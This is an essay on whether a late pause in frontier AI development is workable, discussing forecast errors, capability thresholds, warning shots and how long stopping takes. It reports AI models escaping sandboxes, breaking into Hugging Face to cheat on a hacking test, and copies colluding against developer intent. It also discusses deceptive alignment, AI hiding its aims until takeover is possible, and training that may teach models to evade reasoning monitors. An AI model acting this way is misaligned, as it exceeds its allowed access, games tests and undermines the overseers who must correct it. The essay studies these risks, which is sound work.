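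AI reached this level about seven months earlier than expected from the previous trend, which is a large gap for anyone planning a late pause. On that trend, it would have reached this level in about November 2026. A government planning to pause six months before then would have stopped in May, a month after Anthropic announced the model, whereas a 12-month margin would have been enough.

The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos was not a break in the overall trend, given its size and the time that had passed, although the renewed ability to build larger models was effectively a break. Even so, thezvi thinks AI had become quite scary at hacking. If this is right, fairly ordinary progress took AI past a worrying level in one field, and extending the overall trend would not have shown where that level was.

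The AI Futures Project's forecasts changed a lot more during 2026. The table gives median dates for AI reaching two of the project's milestones, assuming nobody deliberately slows development.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | later than Kokotajlo |
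| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In April, Kokotajlo expected AI to take over coding in mid-2028. By November, he expected it to surpass the best human researchers before then. Surpassing the best researchers is the more advanced milestone, so the change in his forecast is bigger than it looks.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mainly to unexpectedly fast progress in coding. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two forecasting methods, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, and this agreement made Kokotajlo slightly more confident.

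Then METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Agreement between the three methods had been weaker evidence than it seemed, perhaps because the same few people had guessed the inputs for all of them.

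The November forecast could be wrong too. It depends heavily on METR's estimate, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the old one. The group's own methods gave median dates for the superhuman AI researcher that ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028. The group published quickly because it thought the matter was urgent, and warned that there might be errors.

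Small differences in the inputs can move these dates by years. The simplest model in the August update assumes that AI's speed-up of programmers, minus one, grows exponentially until programmers are 20 times as fast, at which point the Automated Coder arrives. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that AI already made them twice as fast and that the excess doubled every five months. It then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

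log₂(19) × 5 ≈ 21 months

and gives a date of May 2028. If the excess doubles every 3.5 months, which is what surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest after an adjustment, the date is November 2027. If AI makes programmers only 1.04 times as fast today, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest plausible figure, it is spring 2030. In an older version of the group's full model, one assumption about how the time horizon grows could move the date from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

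Other experts disagree just as widely. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, estimated about a 6% chance that powerful AI would arrive by the date Anthropic had predicted.

### A threshold people may already have missed

In 2026, well-informed people could not agree on whether AI had already reached a defined level of capability, and forecasting a catastrophe is much harder than checking that.

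Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". A model crosses it if progress is, or is about to become, twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic has the best data on this question. In a public document in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a private version of the document gave a less certain assessment, with a central estimate just below two and a conclusion that exceeding two was plausible.

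METR then spent eleven weeks investigating inside Anthropic, using the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and conducting about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's main capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

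Soon afterwards, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this investigation, thinks Anthropic had already met it, and explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

METR published its conclusion about the models Anthropic had on 15 July even later, on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but said they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If so, outsiders took almost four months to find out, and they had far better access than most governments would.

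### What outsiders can't see

METR's November update on AI research skills covered only public models. Mills, citing more than two dozen sources, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that some have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Anyone who judges by released models will therefore overestimate how far away dangerous capability is.

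Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model. Outsiders learned how good a later unreleased model was at mathematics when an Anthropic mathematician used it to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and security incidents have revealed other abilities. The gap between internal use and public knowledge may grow, because staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models internal.

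Outside reviewers can narrow the gap, but they depend on the company's permission. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because the evidence could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers can't check much of the reasoning. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was more limited and relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

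These reviews are still useful. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk.

A company deciding when to pause can see its own models, so secrecy is less of a problem for it than for a government, but it also has the most to lose from stopping.

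### How experts would set a threshold

In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues at Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI asked 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society how much they agreed with 98 statements (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). The survey distinguished several kinds of threshold. A compute threshold limits the computing power used in training, and a risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm. A capability threshold depends on both what a model can do and what safeguards it has. A "red line" is an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

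The experts generally wanted several kinds of threshold for different purposes, and they didn't want either companies or governments to set them alone. They thought outsiders should be able to verify a threshold and governments should be able to enforce it. They also widely agreed that training compute shouldn't be used by itself, because it is too imperfect a guide to risk.

The experts disagreed on how to justify any particular threshold and how many there should be. Most wanted companies to disclose when a model crossed one, but they did not agree on what companies should do next. They also identified many of the problems that appeared in 2026, including weak tests, unreliable risk estimates, and companies with an interest in underestimating risk.

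The survey is two years old, and Schuett and colleagues warn that its questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. Still, the results suggest that a government looking for an agreed number at which to pause would not have found one.

### Stopping with a wide margin

For people who want to pause now, these errors are a reason to stop long before anyone thinks the threshold is close.

Supporters of a later pause can reply that they only need to find a level of capability that is very probably safe and stop there, without knowing exactly where dangerous capability begins. Anthropic's early warning threshold worked somewhat like this. Models may have crossed it months before people noticed, but METR still judged the catastrophic risk to be low.

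This reply is more convincing if AI improves steadily. Greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonable arguments that progress would be very fast that year, but found in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that it was only somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps despite much bigger training runs. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that every capability it could measure had so far followed the same curve.

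But that curve has become steeper. Greenblatt puts the doubling time of METR's time horizon at 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Someone relying on the historical rate would have expected the horizon to grow 3.3-fold in a year, but the 2025 rate implies 6.5-fold growth.

A steady rise in scores may not mean a steady rise in danger either. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI ability works like a thermometer, where each degree represents the same amount of warming. A small increase in a score could reflect a huge increase in what a model can do, or the reverse.

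A margin also shrinks when progress speeds up. In August, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the best models were gaining 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. As a hypothetical example, suppose danger could begin 30 points above the best public model, and a government plans to pause development at 15 points above it. At the August rate, the government has a year to prepare and a year's margin after that. If progress becomes 1.9 times as fast, each period shrinks to a little over six months. If a company also has an unreleased model that is 5 points stronger, the government has about two months less to prepare.

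The margin works only if somebody can identify a capability level below which catastrophe is very unlikely, the scores track the dangerous abilities, and no single jump in capability is larger than the margin. Whoever decides when to pause also has to know about unreleased models and be willing to stop while everything still seems fine.

The case for stopping now has to assume instead that errors in estimating the threshold are larger than any safety margin that would still leave time to continue development, and that crossing the threshold is so harmful that people can't simply notice and step back. If danger rises gradually, as in Gan's model, stopping slightly late does harm but may not be fatal.

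The evidence from 2026 supports a margin of at least a year. Mythos Preview may have been as much as 13 months ahead of trend in one dangerous skill, and the AI Futures Project's forecasts moved by more than 13 months within a year. If the threshold is near the start of takeoff and the November forecasts are right, a late pause with a one-year margin should begin about now. Someone who expects takeoff in the mid-2030s could use the same margin and still wait for years.

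## Do warning signs come in time, and do people act on them?

Most people who favour a late pause rely on measurements and also expect a *warning shot*, an incident that is harmful or frightening but short of a catastrophe. They expect it to happen before AI reaches the threshold and to make voters, companies and governments more willing to stop. Sceptics have long argued that AI might give no clear warning, and that people might ignore one if it came. In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed incidents that tested these arguments.

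### Smoke without a fire alarm

The best-known doubt comes from *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an October 2017 essay by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. It begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. In five of eight groups of three, nobody responded, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who sat with two actors pretending not to care responded 10% of the time.

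Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky, so each person tries to seem calm while checking how the others react, and sees only calm faces. A fire alarm solves this problem because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has too. An alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false, but nobody looks foolish for leaving when one goes off.

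He predicted that human-level AI would never have such an alarm, because people could always argue about the signs. When a computer does something impressive, we learn partly that AI has improved and partly that the task was easier than we thought. He thinks Deep Blue's victory over the world chess champion in 1997 mostly taught people about chess. Experts might not see human-level AI coming either. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran one.

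In a passage reprinted in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), Yudkowsky concluded that people who wait for certainty will, "in the best case", act too late to help much. In the average case, he thought, they would not act until it was essentially over.

One reader replied that people obey fire alarms largely because they have practised since childhood. If so, a government could choose an event in advance, even a somewhat arbitrary one, and train officials to respond to it. This seems a good answer to the problem of embarrassment, but it doesn't help if nobody agrees on the event beforehand.

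The essay is also about signs that powerful AI is near, but an accident is a different kind of sign. A break-in at a real company is harder to explain away than a victory at chess.

### What Covid taught the pessimists

Even an unmistakable warning might change little. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), Nate Soares of MIRI noted that governments still funded gain-of-function research after Covid had killed many millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. He thought this research should have been far easier to stop than AI, because only a handful of scientists cared about continuing it. AI has enormous commercial interests behind it, and the argument that it could cause a catastrophe is more abstract.

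Commenters answered with cases in which governments had acted forcefully, such as the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Governments also prepared for the Y2K computer bug, tracked dangerous asteroids, and helped secure former Soviet weapons, in some cases before any harm had occurred. A British reader who had worked on pandemic policy concluded that such policy was easy to influence. A defender of Soares replied that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so governments would have to do better than they ever have.

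Soares's main example has changed since then, because the US government banned federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in July 2026. A commenter had asked in 2022 whether a restriction within the next year would change Soares's mind. The ban came almost four years after that question and more than six years after the pandemic began. It weakens the claim that governments never learn from a warning, but it supports the worry that they learn too slowly, since a late pause might have to follow its warning within months.

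### Why a dangerous AI might give no warning

Some early writers on AI safety expected no warning at all. *Preparing for a warning shot* associates this view with Yudkowsky and Bostrom. On this view, an AI that wanted to take control and understood its situation would have good reason to behave well until it was sure of succeeding. People would see nothing wrong until they had already lost control, so a long period without incidents would not show that the AI was safe.

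According to the same essay, this is less likely now because AI's abilities have turned out to be uneven, takeoff may be slow, and developers keep changing their models. An AI that is very good at hacking may still be bad at keeping secrets. It also can't count on having time to wait, because its developer may retrain or replace it next month.

Optimists can build a case on this, which runs roughly as follows:

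1. AI improves gradually and unevenly, so models will misbehave before they are good at hiding it.
2. Some of these failures will harm or alarm people outside the company.
3. The public and politicians will then take the danger more seriously.
4. Incidents will get worse as AI approaches the threshold, so political will should be greatest when a pause is most useful.

Carl Shulman similarly predicted that evidence of spectacular capabilities would create much more political momentum. The US government's action against Anthropic's models in June 2026 also suggests that it can move quickly when it wants to.

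The third step is the most doubtful. Holly Elmore, in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, imagines an AI that kills several thousand intensive-care patients to minimise costs and suffering. The news comes out one hospital at a time, with one blaming a power cut and another a software update. By the time investigators find the cause, most people have moved on, and some of the rest start arguing about end-of-life care.

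Elmore thinks a warning works only if people already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. By her account, even safety researchers have failed at this. They once agreed that catching a model in deceptive alignment, which means pretending to share its developers' aims, would be a reason to shut everything down. But when an Anthropic experiment found something similar, they argued about whether it was what they had meant.

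A warning shot, by definition, stops short of catastrophe, so somebody can always call it a bug that engineers have now fixed. Other people may mainly notice how powerful the AI was and decide to invest more in it.

Shocks can still open what Kingdon called policy windows. A commenter reminded Elmore that ChatGPT's release led to a flurry of policymaking, though little of it lasted.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

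In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with many of the usual safeguards switched off. The models got out of their isolated environment and onto the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

METR and Redwood Research (2026) investigated independently and found that about 1,200 copies of the models had communicated with each other against OpenAI's intentions. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of the copies joined the attack, though a few refused. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning that the activity was "clearly unethical" and that it would not take part.

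Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, before anyone there knew who was responsible. OpenAI (2026) admitted its involvement on 21 July. The immediate harm was limited. The agents obtained some private data, but the incident did not affect OpenAI's customers. The main model involved was a research prototype that the company never meant to release.

There had been earlier signs. The first unauthorised message dates from 12 May, and by late May one OpenAI team had noticed both the messages and some forbidden internet access. The managers who dealt with a resulting system failure in early July did not know how significant this was, and they had the system repaired and restarted the tests. OpenAI's security staff did not uncover the whole problem until 19 July, almost eight weeks after their colleagues had noticed the first signs. Those colleagues did not get word to the right people, which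 was enough to cause the delay even if nobody was embarrassed about raising the alarm.

### Did it count as a warning?

Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reported that observers considered the incident the first real case of losing control of an AI. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" for the company and for the world.

The incident also came close to meeting a standard that one contributor to *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* had proposed beforehand. An adequate warning, the contributor said, would be a model subverting security measures in a way that made sense only if it was misaligned and trying to escape. OpenAI's models did subvert security measures, but they escaped to cheat on a test and showed no sign of trying to stay free. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, an AI research organisation, told Scientific American that "rogue"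 was a fair word for behaviour so far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not if it meant that the model had malicious goals of its own.

Yudkowsky was therefore right that people would argue about the signs, but he seems to have been wrong about the embarrassment. By 2026 the heads of leading companies were saying in public that AI might soon become too powerful to control, and many of their employees had signed the Pacing the Frontier letter. This may still fit his forecast, though, because he allowed that the signs might become blatant very shortly before the end.

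The incident provides little evidence about AI that deliberately waits before acting on a secret aim. These models left thousands of messages about what they were doing. A model that was waiting would not have attacked Hugging Face for test answers, so it would not appear in this record.

### More incidents, and a threshold

OpenAI's disclosure prompted others to check their own records. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic found three cases in which Claude models had reached the internet during hacking tests and entered systems without permission. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that Anthropic had searched more than 141,000 test runs. Two of the affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Meta and Google made similar disclosures.

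These discoveries only partly support the optimists. One public warning led companies to look for others, and they found several. But nobody had recognised those earlier incidents when they happened, so warnings can come in time and still be missed.

OpenAI's own tests gave a different kind of warning. Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a "Critical" level for hacking ability. On 7 August the company decided that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached that level.

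### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI had restricted a model before the break-in became public. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. Staff wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

The stops after July were much bigger. The company announced the first on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

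| What OpenAI stopped | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, over by 18 August | Some research under new controls |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 26 August | Smaller runs to test behaviour and safeguards |
| Many Astra training and testing jobs | Until each met a stricter security standard | Jobs that already met it |
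| Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | ChatGPT and other public services |

The September pause followed another escape. On 20 September an agent that OpenAI meant to keep off the internet found a gap in the restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, later extended the stop to all its most capable models, and announced the wider pause on 25 September. The company had relied on a safety case, a written argument that the training was safe, which assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as admitting that the incident had "exposed a gap" in its controls.

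OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The company said it would not restart the run in which the agent had escaped, and would begin a new one with more alignment training.

These stops were real, and OpenAI wrote that they brought great costs and delays. It estimated that its new monitoring alone uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches. But the company was mainly repairing its containment and monitoring, and it could restart once it judged the repairs good enough. People who support a pause usually want much more time, so that researchers can find out how to make powerful AI safe.

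The stops probably didn't delay dangerous capability much either, since Lifland estimates that postponing a big training run while research continues gains only days. The September pause also stopped testing and tool use, but it lasted only 11 days.

### A trigger that went off

Astra also tests the plan to wait for an agreed trigger. In 2025 OpenAI said that if a model reached a critical level, it would "halt further development" until strong safeguards were in place. In August it thought one of its models might have reached that level.

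OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet the new security standard. This arguably kept the promise, which allowed work to resume with strong safeguards, but the pause was much smaller than many readers of the promise would have expected.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The changes it described at the time made the rules stricter, with more monitoring and stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. But a company that writes its own trigger can also loosen it, and the pressure to do so will be greatest just after the trigger goes off. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made clear that month that he still wanted to release Astra soon, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

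### What politicians and rivals did

In August, US senator Bernie Sanders sent the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta a letter, which thezvi reprints in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Sanders cited the break-ins and the first use of AI to create new viruses, and quoted each company's earlier promise to pause or stop if it could not manage the danger. "That moment is here," he wrote. He said that he and his Senate colleagues would act if the companies did not.

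In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. By early December, Congress had not passed it or any other law requiring a pause.

OpenAI changed its position on regulation as well. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national safety rules and for international standards on when development should slow or stop. He also endorsed four California bills, writing that OpenAI had not previously supported some of them but had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. He described the policy window as open "for now" and urged Congress to act before it adjourned.

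In late September, President Trump agreed with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). But Trump then told reporters, in the same week that OpenAI announced its second pause, that the US was not going to be "putting on brakes" because it was well ahead of China.

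OpenAI's first pause did not start a wave of pauses at other labs either. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving had argued that the situation was now so dangerous that it made sense for a lab to stop alone, and that this would make it easier for others to follow. But days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said that its safeguards were good enough and it did not need to slow down. It pointed to a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic did take some smaller steps. 北京商报 reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training in some reinforcement learning environments.

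### Growing alarm, or getting used to it?

OpenAI's responses in July and September are good evidence that the company, at least, is becoming more willing to act on warning signs. In May its staff saw a warning sign, and the company took almost eight weeks to respond properly. In September its monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a human reviewer received it three minutes later. OpenAI considered the September escape less serious than the earlier incidents but responded with a broader pause. If the company were getting used to such events, we would expect it to react less each time.

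OpenAI also said it expected to pause again. This gives some support to Grace's view that stopping once makes it easier to stop again, although pausing again is much easier for a company that can restart whenever it likes than for a government.

People outside the company changed their minds too. thezvi disagreed with Irving that every lab should stop at once, but was "a lot less confident" in that disagreement than two weeks earlier. In 2022 a reader of Soares's essay had cited a prediction market that gave only a 7% chance that a prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. Another reader had suggested that a warning shot might persuade the leading labs to slow down even if governments did nothing, which is fairly close to what happened.

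On the other reading, people are already becoming less alarmed. Each pause ended with a repair, which makes the problem look like ordinary computer security. By late September OpenAI was also reviewing cases in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites, and the agencies reported little or no harm. After enough such cases, people may conclude that AI agents sometimes break into things and that it doesn't matter much, which is the normalisation Elmore warned about.

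Polls could help separate the two readings if pollsters asked similar samples the same question before and after July 2026. The wording matters because someone who wants AI to "slow down" may not want governments to stop it. Even a clear rise in support might not mean much. Elmore thinks most people already favour a pause but care more about other things, so it would be more useful to know how many would change their vote over a pause.

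Each reading is probably true of some people. OpenAI and some politicians became more willing to act, while the president, who has far more power to impose a pause, did not. A late pause depends on whether willingness to act grows faster than AI capabilities, and AI was improving faster than forecasters had expected. In the four and a half months after OpenAI's disclosure, the strongest response to the warnings was one company's 11-day halt to its most advanced work.

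Future warnings may also be harder to see. Companies now train their models not to do the things that caused these incidents. The agent that escaped in September did so despite training that already penalised such behaviour. Such training could instead teach a model to avoid getting caught. OpenAI relies heavily on reading its models' written reasoning, which does not always reflect their real aims. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make such deception less likely, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). If that fails, the public would be unable to tell whether a year with few incidents meant that the models had become safer or better at hiding what they do.

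## How long does stopping take, and does it get harder?

A government that decides to act on a warning can't stop AI development immediately. It first has to win enough support, write rules, negotiate with other countries and set up ways to check compliance. AI keeps improving in the meantime, so anyone who wants to stop at a particular level of capability has to decide well before AI reaches it.

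### From a decision to a stop

Switching off a training run is quick, but people can take much longer to respond to a problem. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. According to Fortune, OpenAI also designed its new monitoring to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and staff must pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Before OpenAI had these rules, almost eight weeks passed between the first signs of the Hugging Face problem and a proper response.

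A national stop takes longer because the government has to find the legal authority to act, define which work is forbidden, and check that companies obey. American agencies normally have to publish a draft rule and consider comments before a rule takes effect. Congress might have to exempt an AI regulator from these procedures for the regulator to keep up with AI. Companies could also sue, with a fairly strong case against a ban on publishing research, because the First Amendment protects research papers as speech. The closest precedent for such a ban is the Atomic Energy Act, which classifies sensitive nuclear research.

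For a treaty, governments also have to convince each other. One participant in the online debate about pausing expected governments to build support, work out how to track chips, negotiate, try again when the first talks failed, and then wait perhaps two more years for the agreement to take effect. Another thought the US government could get about 80% of the way quickly by telling the big American companies to stop and settling the details later. This participant expected persuading China and arranging monitoring to take longer, but probably not long enough for Chinese companies to catch up.

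The earlier moratoria suggest that both have a point.

| What stopped | First stop | Lasting rules | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | Late 1958 | August 1963 | Almost five years |
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | July 1974 | July 1976 | Two years |
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | May 2025 | July 2026 | 14 months |

In each case, an informal or emergency stop came first, and lasting rules followed at least a year later. The nuclear moratorium collapsed before the treaty was ready. A quick AI stop would have to hold for a similar period until lasting rules were ready.

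Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, allows much more time. As summarised in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the US and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI is as good as top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies train models only in audited clusters. The six-year gap between agreement and pause is partly deliberate, because the plan is to pause with very capable AI. But the gap is four times as long as the takeoff in Gan's scenario, so the plan depends on the two countries slowing AI down long before they stop it.

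### The June withdrawal

The US government showed in June 2026 how fast it can act. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off every foreign national from both models, including its own foreign employees. The order arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for all its customers. Its other models kept running.

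The government was reacting to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the researchers' method more than 99% of the time. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Anthropic restored access to both models on 1 July.

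All this happened without a new law. The government has not published the order, but it most likely relied on the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. That act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may help somebody develop weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but never one this broad.

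People who expect a fast response to a future emergency can reasonably cite this case, but withdrawing a released model is very different from stopping development. The order restricted who could use two finished models, and Anthropic could still train their successors. Its foreign employees lost access to its newest models, which may have slowed research a little. Other companies could also keep developing models.

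Withdrawing a model is also much easier to check than stopping development. Customers notice at once when a model disappears, but outsiders can't see whether a company is still training the next one. To stop development, a government has to decide which experiments count as development, cover every developer and get inspectors into data centres.

Withdrawal also does not delete the model, so staff may still be able to use it and thieves may be able to steal it. Withdrawal works only while the developer controls every copy. As Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, a developer loses that control once it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work. The Commerce Department therefore could not have recalled an open model.

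The government has taken much longer to write lasting rules. A presidential order in early June called for a "voluntary framework" for frontier models. Officials reportedly finished it in early August but declined to make it public, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered.

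### Six months' notice in an 18-month takeoff

Gan's 18-month scenario shows why these delays matter. It uses an index of AI capability that runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at top-expert-dominating AI. Because progress speeds up, AI takes about 15 months to reach the halfway point and only about three more to reach 1.

Suppose a government wants AI development to stop at the halfway point, month 15, and stopping takes six months from the day it gives the order. It has to give the order at month 9, when the index is only about 0.18.

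That figure follows from Gan's equations, in which progress speeds up for two reasons. Growing computing power doubles research capacity every year, and better AI makes the same computing power ten times as productive by the end of the takeoff. Adding up the progress from the start gives this capability after t months:

−log₁₀(1 − 0.492 × (2^(t/12) − 1))

At month 9, 2^(9/12) is about 1.68. The expression inside the logarithm is then about 0.66, and the index is about 0.18. The same formula gives the results for other delays:

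| Time needed to stop | When to give the order | Capability at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Month 14 | 0.41 |
| 3 months | Month 12 | 0.29 |
| 6 months | Month 9 | 0.18 |
| 12 months | Month 3 | 0.04 |
| 24 months | 9 months before takeoff | below 0 |

This is only an illustration, since the six months is an assumption and the scenario is based on the AI Futures Project's guesses. A slower takeoff would give the government more time.

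Still, the officials in this example would struggle to order the stop in time. At month 9, the takeoff is half over, but AI has covered less than a fifth of the distance. If they assumed that average pace would continue, they would expect AI to reach the halfway point in month 25. If they waited until AI actually reached it, AI would match top experts three months before the stop took effect.

The example also makes the deadlines in Gan's other paper earlier. In that paper's main scenario, a pause starting in month 15.9 or later does more harm than good, so a government that needs six months to stop has to decide before month 10. Full-speed development exceeds the strict monthly limit on danger at month 13.1, so to stay within that limit the government has to decide around month 7, when the index is about 0.12.

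### Why a later halt might be harder

So far we have assumed that the delay is the same whenever the government decides to stop. People who want to pause now often argue that stopping will also get harder as AI improves.

One reason is that AI as capable as a human would be enormously valuable, so companies would lose more by pausing and would lobby harder against it. If they list on the stock market, a pause would also hurt pension funds and small investors, whom politicians may find harder to ignore than a few technology executives. A listing could also help a little, because companies have to tell investors about serious risks. Anthropic told investors that it might soon reach its threshold for accelerated research.

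The pressure may also distort companies' judgement. A company close to dangerous capability knows that a pause will cost it revenue and that a rival may build the dangerous AI anyway, while the catastrophe it would be pausing to avoid may never happen. Its executives therefore have a strong motive to believe evidence that favours continuing. A company that saves its lead for a last-minute pause is relying on them to judge the risk well when that is hardest.

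AI could also make secret research easier. As long as AI research requires large teams of specialists, a government can monitor it by watching a few companies. If one person with the latest model could do the same work alone, inspectors would have far more places to check. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, similarly argue that a coordinated pause becomes more difficult as more groups become able to do frontier development. The Claude agents that did safety research for about $4 an hour suggest that research labour is already getting cheap. But they worked on small models, and training a frontier model still requires many chips, which are harder to hide than researchers.

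Some people also worry that a future model could fill the internet with convincing articles against a pause. Workers already use AI to help win over managers and customers. Campaigners for a pause could use AI too, but AI companies have more money and computing power. This worry is more speculative than the others because nobody knows how many minds such articles would change.

AI that can replace most human workers could change the economy and politics so much that a plan made today would no longer work.

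The record so far doesn't show that stopping gets steadily harder. AI companies are much bigger businesses than in 2023, when no leading company paused. Yet in 2026 OpenAI twice stopped some of its most important work, and the government took two models off the market. But these stops were short, and the companies expected to resume. A pause of several years would threaten their whole business, so they would have much more reason to fight it.

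### MIRI's draft agreement

The technical obstacles are easier to quantify than the political ones. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, the US and China lead a coalition that prevents anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe, which could take decades. The agreement limits training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual steps of arithmetic that chips perform:

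- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations requires approval and monitoring.
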